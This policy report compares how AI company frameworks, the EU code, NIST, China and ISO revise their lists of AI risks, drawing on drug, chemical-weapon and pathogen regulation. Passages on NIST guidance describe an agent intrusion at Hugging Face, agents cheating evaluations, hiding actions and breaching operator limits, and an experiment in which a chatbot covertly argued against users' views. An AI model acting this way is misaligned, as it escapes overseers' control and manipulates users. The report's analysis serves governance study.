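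Under the July definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires roughly the following:

current rate of progress ≥ 2 × the higher of (expected rate without significant AI help, fastest past rate without it)

It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the acceleration, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

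Suppose the fastest past rate was 10 points a year on some measure of capability. Without AI, progress would now have slowed to 6 points a year, but AI raises it to 15. That is two and a half times what people would have achieved alone, and AI accounts for more than half of the progress. However, 15 is only one and a half times the past record, so this part of the threshold has not been met.

Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall trend may just continue. The aim is coherent, but the definition is a weaker measure of how much the company already depends on AI for its research. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. Still, outsiders have more trouble judging how close a company is to a threshold when the threshold's definition changes three times in five months.

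On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that only a small number of employees could steal a model and that these employees didn't significantly affect the risk in question. That may be right, but a company has an interest in relaxing a requirement that it will soon have to meet.

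### What happened to manipulation

Persuasion was one of the four risks that OpenAI tracked in its first Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 the company removed it from the framework and planned to rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

In the same revision, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. Some experts praised the clearer categories and the attention to dangers such as self-replication, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

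The EU code specified harmful manipulation as a systemic risk 86 days later, on 10 July. Google DeepMind added it to its framework 74 days after that, on 22 September, based on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people (Google DeepMind, 2025). The EU code may not have caused the change, since Google may already have been preparing it.

| Document | How it treats manipulation | Does it define a capability level? |
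|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Leaves it to other policies | No |
| EU code, July 2025 | One of four specified risks | Requires signatories to define measurable tiers |
| Google DeepMind framework, April 2026 | Covers severe harm from misuse | Yes, one exploratory level |
| OpenAI governance framework, May 2026 | Covers influence operations and similar campaigns | No |
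| Anthropic scaling policy, July 2026 | Has no threshold for it | No |

OpenAI's governance framework brought manipulation back as a risk 408 days after the company had dropped persuasion. The framework defines three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN harm and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It also states that OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks. The company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release is often more useful than testing a model beforehand.

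This is difficult to reconcile with the code, which requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of every identified risk. They also can't replace measurable tiers with other criteria for a specified risk. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail in the unredacted framework. If it hasn't, the company has listed the category without fully applying it.

The definitions also differ. OpenAI emphasises organised campaigns, such as election interference. The EU's definition includes attempts to influence a few powerful decision-makers, with particular emphasis on long conversations and influence that people can't detect. A model reaches Google's level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. A model could therefore fall within the EU's category but remain below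 Google's threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic now each include manipulation in a compliance document, but not among the dangers tracked in their main safety policy. The EU code has made the category harder for companies to ignore, but they still don't all give it the same priority.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Of these texts, only Anthropic's July policy came after the first of two large 2026 studies of AI persuasion. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

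In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) describe an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

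The June study supports including manipulation on the list because it shows that AI can influence what people do with their money as well as their stated opinions. Both studies show that researchers can measure persuasion, which weakens any argument that manipulation should be left out because it can't be tested. A developer could compare each new model's persuasiveness with that of professional canvassers before release.

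The November result supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring, at least for political persuasion on its own service. Secret persuasion had little effect, although it is the form users would find hardest to resist and regulators would find hardest to detect. Open persuasion had a much larger effect, but people know it is happening, and a company can look for organised campaigns among its users. Monitoring is much less useful once a company has released a model that anyone can download and run privately.

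Small effects can still matter if a system reaches enough people. If the November results held in a population of 10 million, eight weeks of secret persuasion would shift opinion by the equivalent of 100,000 people. Open conversations could produce the same shift by reaching about 476,000 people. Someone who controls a popular chatbot might prefer the weaker, secret method because it could reach everyone who already uses the service.

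Secrecy may not explain the whole gap between the two methods. The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up, so some users may have heard few arguments. The experiment also covered only one kind of political opinion, and its result may not apply to personal decisions or to a senior official who consults the same assistant every day.

Neither study shows harm on the scale that the frameworks are meant to prevent. Persuading someone to donate to charity can be harmless or good, and success in a debate doesn't show that a model could sway an election. The evidence is strong enough to justify testing for manipulation, but it doesn't establish how much persuasive ability would make a model too dangerous to release.

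The June result also makes it harder to set tiers. AI has apparently already passed one level that would be easy to measure, "more persuasive than a professional canvasser". The EU code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so developers would need a higher one, such as the ability to change a well-informed person's mind on an important decision and keep it changed for months. The scientific panel could help define such a tier, since manipulation is among the subjects of its first projects.

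### Fast changes in both directions

Company frameworks can change quickly. Anthropic published four updates in the 134 days after its February 2026 rewrite, while a delegated act would typically take about 243 days from finished draft to entry into force. Google DeepMind could add manipulation to its framework without waiting for a legislature, but OpenAI could drop persuasion from its own just as easily.

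Anthropic made the largest recent change to a company's promises. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks at acceptable levels. The 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone.

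Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, which it admits will often be too little.

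GovAI thinks being honest about these limits is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. This concern is reasonable because the original policy influenced many other frameworks.

The other two developers also take competitors into account. Google DeepMind may consider whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already available, since its own release would then add less risk. According to Fortune, OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

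This reasoning can make every release look acceptable while the total risk rises. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1%, and society would tolerate 2%. One company releases a poorly protected model, which raises the chance to 3%. A second company's similar model might add only 0.2 percentage points, because attackers can already use the first. The second release looks minor, although the total is now 3.2%. If the first company later fixes its safeguards, attackers can switch to the second model, so the risk stays high.

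At the July meeting, the AI Office told signatories that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A complete ban would put careful companies at a disadvantage if an unsafe competitor operated outside the EU's reach, but a generous exception would let the least careful developer weaken everyone else's rules.

Competition can also improve standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. Requiring companies to publish their frameworks with changelogs helps them learn about good ideas they can copy.

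The EU code limits how far signatories can weaken their frameworks, because they can't drop any of the four specified risks and must explain every change to the AI Office. Categories that a company adopts voluntarily have less protection. If Anthropic removed energy and robotics from its research threshold, for example, the code would require it to keep assessing those dangers only if its own search identified them as systemic risks.

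## NIST profiles and other official guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes voluntary AI guidance for a wide audience, including hospitals, banks and start-ups that use AI but don't develop it. The EU code's safety chapter and the company frameworks apply to a much smaller group, frontier developers. NIST adds new subjects mainly through profiles, which apply a general framework to one technology, sector or use.

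### Why a profile can leave the framework alone

Congress called for an AI risk framework in 2020. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the agency held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023.

The first part of the framework explains how to think about AI risk and describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security, privacy and fairness. The second part sorts the practical work into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies and decides who is responsible. Under "map", it works out who will use a system, for what purpose, and what could go wrong. Under "measure", it tests for those problems, and under "manage", it decides which to tackle first and deals with them. A web summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 19 categories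 and 72 subcategories beneath these functions.

Few of these tasks depend on the kind of AI involved. A bank can follow the same steps for a credit-scoring model and for an agent that moves money, even though their risks are quite different. When a new technology emerges, NIST can keep the functions and write a separate document that lists the technology's risks and suggests actions to address them. DLA Piper's *NIST releases its Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) describes the generative AI profile as a technology-specific implementation of the framework.

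Organisations can keep the procedures they have built around the framework, and drafters don't have to reargue the parts that still work. But the number of guidance documents grows. A hospital that connects a chatbot to its equipment might eventually need the framework, the Generative AI Profile and separate profiles on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

### Twelve risks in 270 days

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 57 days before the framework came out and too late to influence it much. NIST set up a public working group on generative AI in June 2023. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 then gave NIST 270 days to produce a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST published a draft on 29 April 2024 and the final profile on 26 July, the order's deadline.

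The draft listed 12 risks and more than 400 possible actions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*. The final text has the same number of risks but only a little over 200 actions. The risks are:

- easier access to information about CBRN weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
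- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, which includes trusting a system too much or becoming attached to it
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security, which includes AI help for hackers
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning faults in data or software from suppliers

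The revision lag from ChatGPT's release to the final profile was 604 days. More than half of that, 334 days, passed before the order. Drafting took another 182 days, and consultation and final edits took 88. There was no transition stage because voluntary guidance can be used as soon as it is published.

Measuring from ChatGPT's release greatly understates the lag for some of the twelve risks, because researchers had described false and toxic output from language models years earlier.

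### What the profile caught early and what it left out

The profile was ahead of the severe-risk lists on two harms. Under human-AI configuration, it mentions emotional entanglement with AI systems, so NIST had emotional dependence on an official list about three months before the Florida lawsuit over a companion app. It also named non-consensual intimate images and synthetic child sexual abuse material 17 months before the Grok episode and about 28 months before the EU's ban applied.

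NIST could include these harms because its list, unlike the EU code's or California's, sets no minimum severity and so also covers harms that affect people one at a time. But the list had no effect on companies that ignored it, and X could release its image editor without consulting the profile.

Loss of control isn't one of the twelve risks. NIST limited the profile to risks already supported by evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) likewise describes its subject as "specific known risks". This limit probably helped NIST meet its deadline, since drafters didn't have to settle disputes about future systems, but it also left the profile with little guidance on preventing a breach like the one in 2026.

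The information security category deals with people who use AI to attack computers and with attacks on AI systems. An agent that starts an attack on its own initiative fits neither description well. The profile also has little on agents that coordinate with copies of themselves, cheat an evaluation or hide what they have done, and little on AI that speeds up AI research. Its advice on suppliers and excessive trust is still useful to a company that deploys an agent, but it doesn't explain how to contain one.

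### An instruction to remove subjects

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The administration presented the change as a way to protect free speech and keep ideology out of AI.

The instruction concerns the 2023 framework, but three of the profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover closely related subjects. How much protection would be lost depends on how NIST words the revision. It could delete a reference to inclusion and still advise a hospital to check whether a diagnostic model works equally well for all its patients. If it deleted that advice too, fewer organisations would run the check.

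As of 5 December 2026, 500 days after the Action Plan, NIST had not published the revised framework. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page described a revision as under way in June, and the page for the framework's text gave the same status in August. Deleting references takes little technical work, so the delay suggests that NIST is attempting a broader revision or has given the task low priority.

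NIST's own pages show that no second edition of the AI RMF exists, but some websites have reported one. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes its supposed contents. A company that believed such a report could waste money on consultants to comply with an edition that doesn't exist. NIST could make these errors less likely by publishing a dated list of current versions and planned changes.

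In January 2025, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) credited the Generative AI Profile partly to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked that month. By June 2026, NIST had removed the credit but kept the profile. The revocation did, however, end the federal power to update compute thresholds.

A change of government can also change the terms agencies use. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term. NIST has renamed current projects but not earlier publications, so related documents now use different names for the same technology.

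This matters because the guidance is supposed to give people a common language. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds, so someone outside the United States could reasonably assume that NIST's new documents don't apply to an ordinary chatbot.

### Where the newer projects stand

NIST's work, which has no deadline, has moved more slowly. Its cybersecurity profile applies the agency's separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI, covering how to protect AI systems, use AI for defence, and resist attacks that use AI. NIST published a concept paper in February 2025 and a preliminary draft in December. By then, more than 6,500 people had joined the group contributing to the profile, according to D2P Magazine.

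ClearanceJobs (2025) reported that the next version, the initial public draft, would appear early in 2026. Instead, the preliminary draft attracted more than 1,400 comments, and NIST (2026) scheduled working sessions starting on 28 April to discuss possible changes. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST's (2025) roadmap includes a third workshop, and perhaps a second public draft, before the final text.

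The profile has therefore been in development for about 22 months, while the Generative AI Profile took nine months from order to final text. The number of comments explains only part of the difference, since one person spending 15 minutes on each could read them all in about nine working weeks. Settling disagreements takes longer, but the 2023 order set a deadline for the Generative AI Profile, and this profile has no similar deadline.

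NIST is preparing security overlays for AI systems, including agents. An overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's large security catalogue, adapted to a particular use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, which is older and better understood, and as of 2 December the project page listed no draft for agents.

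In early 2026 NIST also began the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The work started with requests for evidence, and Pillsbury (2026) lists three submission deadlines between 9 March and 2 April.

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST concept note dated 7 April, proposes a profile to help critical infrastructure operators decide when AI is trustworthy enough for industrial control systems and other high-stakes equipment. Operators could also use the profile to tell suppliers what they need. At the end of September, NIST's main page on the subject, *Super intelligence*, still listed only the concept note.

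NIST has moved faster with its taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Hamin and colleagues (2026) published a draft of a new edition on 9 November, following the 2025 edition. According to NIST's (2026) bulletin that day, the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. Each edition's number also includes the year, so readers can easily see which one is current.

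| Project | Started | Latest public step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of the 2023 framework | Instruction, July 2025 | In progress, no public draft |
| Cybersecurity profile | Concept paper, February 2025 | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Security overlays, including agents | Concept paper, August 2025 | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026 |
| Critical-infrastructure profile | Concept note, April 2026 | Concept note |
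| Taxonomy of attacks, 2026 edition | Builds on the 2025 edition | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |
| Method for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks | Not announced | Draft, open for comment since 24 November |

The last project, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), could be particularly useful for shared risk lists. "Uplift" is the extra help a person gets from a model compared with other tools, and developers need to measure it before they can set a threshold for CBRN harm. A common method would let regulators compare results across companies.

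NIST (2026) argues that AI safeguards need continuous monitoring and updating, citing as support a mathematical proof it announced in June that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Several NIST projects do not yet follow this approach.

### Guidance after the agent breach

The fastest response came from outside the profile system. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. This was 92 days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

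NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several of the recommendations address what went wrong in the summer. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, limits on communication between agents, a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway for any network access. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes often.

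The document also defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident but didn't.

Under this definition, an investigator can identify a control incident from the agent's actions and instructions, without deciding whether the agent had a goal of its own. The definition therefore avoids the dispute about misalignment that followed the UN panel's brief. It also explicitly includes development and evaluation, stages where lawyers question whether the EU's AI Act applies.

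However, if a criminal hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event isn't primarily a control incident under their definition. Existing cybersecurity guidance covers such attacks, but a company counting only control incidents would leave them out. The agencies have also left a common severity scale for future work, and without one a regulator would struggle to use the definition as a trigger for legal duties.

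Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for outside reports. But it is mainly for organisations that run agents, and a company in Hugging Face's position also needs to know how to recognise and stop someone else's agent. Notification is also voluntary, so a victim can't rely on being told.

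NIST had started looking at AI incidents before the breach became public. It held a workshop on 14 May with more than 400 participants and published the results on 2 November, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report took 172 days, almost twice as long as the emergency guidance. It identifies further work, including updating NIST's general advice on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

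### Revising the whole text, in China and at ISO

China revises its main guidance as a single document. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and a second edition on 15 September 2025. Like the NIST framework, it creates no legal duties by itself.

The first edition divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. It already mentioned weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control. The second edition added a third group for wider effects, including disruption to employment, pressure on resources and emotional dependence on humanlike AI. It also gave more attention to flaws that spread through open-source models and introduced a principle of preventing loss of control.

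The new framework addressed emotional dependence about five months before the International AI Safety Report's second full edition. China's internet regulator followed up with draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025, 103 days after the framework was published. The NIST profile had mentioned the same harm earlier, but this led to no comparable federal rule in the United States.

A single text makes it easy to know which risks are on the list and which version is current, but every revision can reopen old arguments. This is less of a problem in China, where the government has more control over the outcome, than it would be in a consultation with thousands of participants. One revision isn't enough to show whether the yearly pace will last.

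The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revises its standards much more slowly. Its national members review each international standard at least every five years and vote to keep, revise or withdraw it. ISO and its partner body, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, their main standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. Its first review is due by the end of 2028, and a full revision can take about three more years. ISO could therefore take around eight years to update the text for a danger that emerged just after publication.

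ISO can start a review early, amend part of a standard or publish a separate one on a new subject. The slow cycle is also useful to companies, which pay auditors to certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001 and would have to pay again if the standard changed often. Like the NIST framework, the standard mainly describes how to manage risk, so it becomes outdated more slowly than a list of dangers would. Members from many countries vote, so no single government can order ISO to delete a subject.

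### How much the guidance is used

Organisations don't have to tell NIST when they use a profile, so adoption is hard to measure. Thousands of people joined the cybersecurity group, which shows interest in the drafting, but some may never apply the result. There appears to be no reliable figure for how many organisations changed their procedures after the Generative AI Profile came out. It would be useful to survey companies that already used the 2023 framework about what they did differently after the profile's release.

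The indirect evidence is mixed. The US State Department based a human rights profile on the NIST framework, which suggests that other bodies find the format useful. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's. Security teams evidently want help connecting the frameworks, but with so many available, a new NIST profile can easily go unread.

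Regulators can give voluntary guidance more force. KPMG expects that they may use the cybersecurity profile as a benchmark for whether a company took proper care. Regulators can also write their own guidance, as the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, did when it produced a framework for its examiners with illustrative risk tiers for agents. Banks have stronger reasons to follow this framework because the examiners who inspect them will use it.

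Some state laws refer to standards directly. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to a company that discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

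The Texas approach keeps the law current without a new vote and gives companies a financial reason to follow revisions. It also makes state law depend on federal political choices. If NIST removed harmful bias from the profile, a company in Texas could rely on the defence without doing any of the work on bias that the profile now recommends, even though the legislature had never considered the change.

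## How other fields keep lists of hazards current

Most of the AI procedures are only a few years old, and several have never been used to change a list. Regulators of illegal drugs, chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens have kept lists of hazards for much longer, and they regularly face new hazards that their lists omit. Their records show which parts of a revision procedure save time.

### New drugs in the EU

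Chemists keep making substances that imitate illegal drugs but aren't yet on any list. European laboratories detected 50 of them for the first time in 2025, according to Euronews (2026). The EU's drugs agency, the EUDA, runs an early warning system that collects reports from police, customs and forensic laboratories through a contact point in each member state.

The formal procedure starts when the agency, the Commission or a majority of member states is concerned that a substance might pose health or social risks across the EU. The EU's 2023 regulation on the agency sets a deadline for almost every later step. After asking other EU bodies for information, the agency has five weeks to write an initial report, or six if it is dealing with several similar drugs. The Commission then has two weeks to request a risk assessment, and the agency has six weeks to deliver it. The Commission can extend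 the six-week deadline if the agency gives good reasons.

The Commission then adds the drug to the list through a delegated act, the same type of measure that can change the AI Act's compute threshold. It has less freedom to wait than under the AI Act. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/2103* (2017) requires it to act "without undue delay". If it decides within six weeks of receiving the assessment that no listing is necessary, it must explain why to Parliament and the Council. They have two months to object to a listing, compared with three for a change under the AI Act, and member states then have up to six months to apply it.

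By June 2022, the European Commission had used this power to adopt four delegated acts covering ten substances, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022).

The stimulant 2-MMC is an example of how the procedure works. Swedish customs officers seized about 100 grams of it on 14 March 2014, and the agency notified the other member states 55 days later, according to the EUDA. Seizures then became rare, with only nine between 2018 and 2021. The drug returned in 2022, and by the end of 2024 authorities had recorded another 45.7 tonnes, nearly all of it shipped from India to the Netherlands. The agency began intensive monitoring in July 2024 and started the formal procedure in February 2025.

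| Step for 2-MMC | Legal deadline | Completed | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency collects data from 28 February 2025 and writes initial report | Five or six weeks | 4 April 2025 | 35 |
| Commission requests a risk assessment and agency delivers it | Two weeks, then six | 27 May 2025 | 53 |
| Commission adopts delegated act | None fixed | 14 October 2025 | 140 |
| Parliament and Council examine it, then it enters into force | Two months to object, plus publication | 12 January 2026 | 90 |
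| Member states change national law | Six months | Due 12 July 2026 | 181 |

The experts met their deadlines and took 88 of the 499 days. The Commission, which had no fixed date for adopting the act, took 140 days. The longest delay came before the formal procedure began, because no deadline applies until someone decides that a drug is worrying enough. The drug had been on the EU market since 2013, and almost 11 years passed between the Swedish seizure and the start of data collection, although there was little of the drug for much of that time.

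When the EU moved to control 2-MMC, 21 member states already controlled it in some way, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025). By then, five countries had reported eight deaths with confirmed exposure to the drug.

The same directive added a related drug, 4-BMC, although no country had attributed a death or a confirmed poisoning to it. The Commission relied largely on the drug's resemblance to others whose dangers were better understood. Chemists can often predict a substance's effects from its structure, so regulators can act before many people are harmed. AI evaluators can't yet predict a model's dangerous capabilities from its design with similar confidence.

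### Banning first and assessing later

The United States can ban a drug temporarily while officials decide whether to ban it for good. *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2020), an order from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, explains that the agency must find a temporary ban necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The agency has to consider only three of the eight factors required for a permanent ban, namely the pattern of abuse, its scale, and the risk to public health. The temporary ban lasts two years, with a possible third year if the permanent procedure has begun.

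The US and EU responses to isotonitazene, a powerful synthetic opioid, can be compared directly. The drug appeared in both markets around April 2019. The EU drugs agency, then called the EMCDDA, began formal data collection on 28 February 2020, and the DEA notified the US health department of its plans three days later. The temporary US ban took effect 171 days after that notice, when the drug had been linked to at least 19 US deaths. EU member states had until 3 June 2021 to apply their bans, according to the EMCDDA, 461 days after data collection began. The DEA made its ban permanent in November 2021, before the temporary one expired.

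Temporary powers don't guarantee speed. The DEA took 483 days from notifying the health department to issuing a temporary order on two related opioids, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. Temporary bans can also last much longer than planned. The DEA temporarily banned substances related to fentanyl in February 2018, and Congress kept extending the ban, as the agency's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* describes. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025.

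British ministers can also ban a drug for up to a year on the advice of an expert council, which then assesses it fully. Since 2016 they have needed this power less, because the Psychoactive Substances Act prohibits supplying almost anything people take for its effect on the brain, with exemptions for products such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. According to the DEA's 2020 order, this law already covered isotonitazene in the UK.

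### Small chemical changes

Drug makers can avoid a ban on one molecule by selling a slightly different one. Between August 2020 and July 2024, the DEA temporarily banned ten nitazenes, the family of drugs that includes isotonitazene. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025) then added seven more, which had appeared in 2023 and 2024.

A generic definition deals with this by banning a basic chemical structure together with specified variations on it. If a chemist can attach any of five groups of atoms at each of four places on a molecule, there are 625 (5^4) possible variants. One generic definition could cover them all, whereas an agency that banned seven at a time would need 90 orders. But the definition also covers harmless or medically useful variants, and researchers need permission to find out which ones those are.

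Producers can still switch to another chemical family. China banned nitazenes as a group in July 2025, and the EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026) reports that the ban probably explains the recent rise of orphines, a different family of opioids. According to Euronews, European authorities have identified nine new orphines and linked them to more than 30 deaths.

Britain's 2016 law is harder to avoid because it defines drugs by their effect, so changing a drug's chemistry doesn't exempt it if the effect remains. However, prosecutors may have to prove that effect, while for a listed drug they only have to identify the molecule. Even that can be difficult, because some European laboratories don't distinguish 2-MMC from two close relatives with the same atoms in a different arrangement.

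A compute threshold resembles a generic definition. It covers every model made in a certain way, including untested models and some harmless ones. Developers can fall outside it by finding a more efficient method, as drug makers do by finding a new structure, although most developers seek efficiency to save money, not to escape the rules. Capability-based definitions are closer to the British approach. They cover a dangerous model no matter how its developer made it, but somebody has to prove what it can do.

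### A nerve agent that was illegal before it was listed

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichoks during the Cold War, but the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, didn't list them.

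The agents were already illegal as weapons, even while unlisted. Since taking effect in 1997, the treaty has banned all toxic chemicals except those meant for permitted purposes, such as medicine, industry or research on protection. The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose.

The separate purpose of the schedules is to specify what governments should declare and inspectors should check. Costanzi Research explains that listing the Novichoks made them subject to the treaty's verification rules, which are particularly strict for Schedule 1, the group that includes the best-known nerve agents. Before then, a laboratory could have held a small quantity of a Novichok, supposedly for protective research, without making the declarations required for listed agents.

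The treaty has a fast procedure for technical changes to its schedules. Any member state can propose a change, and an Executive Council of 41 member states has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting it. If the council recommends the change and no country objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. Otherwise it goes to the annual conference of all members.

In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The executive council of the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, supported the proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. Russia made a competing proposal covering five groups of chemicals, which the council declined to recommend in February. The conference of member states approved the joint proposal and a revised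 version of the Russian one on 27 November. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect, which was 826 days after the Salisbury attack.

The delay is much longer if measured from the first public evidence. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov publicly revealed the secret programme behind the Novichoks in 1992, which makes it a delay of almost 28 years. Governments had a reason to be reluctant, because a precise public description of a danger can help people who want to create it. The same concern applies to AI. A regulator could describe a dangerous AI capability in general terms and share the detailed tests only with developers and approved evaluators.

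The general ban also makes an incomplete list less dangerous. The conference didn't list the fifth group of chemicals in Russia's original proposal, which some sources had described as alternative structures for Novichoks. Those chemicals are still illegal as weapons, even though they aren't subject to the stricter checks on listed chemicals.

### A two-year review that took almost five

American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, secure these materials and have their staff screened. The health and agriculture departments keep the lists of these pathogens and toxins, and must by law review them every two years. The agriculture department interprets this as a requirement to start each review within two years of completing the previous one, which it said it did for the latest review (Federal Register, 2024).

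A review that starts on time can still take years to finish. One of the agriculture department's two-yearly reviews took almost five years. The department asked for comments on possible removals in March 2020 and published a proposed rule in January 2024, according to APHIS (2024), its animal and plant health service. The final rules came out on 17 December 2024 and took effect on 16 January 2025.

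That review removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people. APHIS expects the change to help vaccine and diagnostic test research, which the security rules had held back. The health department also considered listing hantaviruses, which rodents can pass to people, but decided against it.

Earlier revisions added agents, sometimes slowly. The health department listed the SARS coronavirus in 2012, nine years after the SARS outbreak. It moved faster in 2021, when it added certain laboratory-made combinations of the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. This entry covers a type of engineered virus rather than a single natural species, so it works partly like a generic definition for drugs.

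Removing an agent is easier to justify than removing an AI risk category. Scientists keep studying *Brucella* after it leaves the list, and probably study it more because the work is cheaper, but AI developers may stop testing for a danger once it is off the list.

### Temporary listing for AI

The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter proposed emergency updates that would take effect immediately, somewhat like a temporary ban.

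A temporary AI category could require tests rather than ban anything. While the scientific panel assessed a new danger, the AI Office could require developers to spend 12 months testing for it and reporting the results. This would be much less burdensome than a drug ban and would produce the evidence needed for a permanent decision. Suppose the office had had this power when a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion app in October 2024. If it had moved as quickly as the DEA did with isotonitazene, developers would have been testing for emotional dependence by about April 2025.

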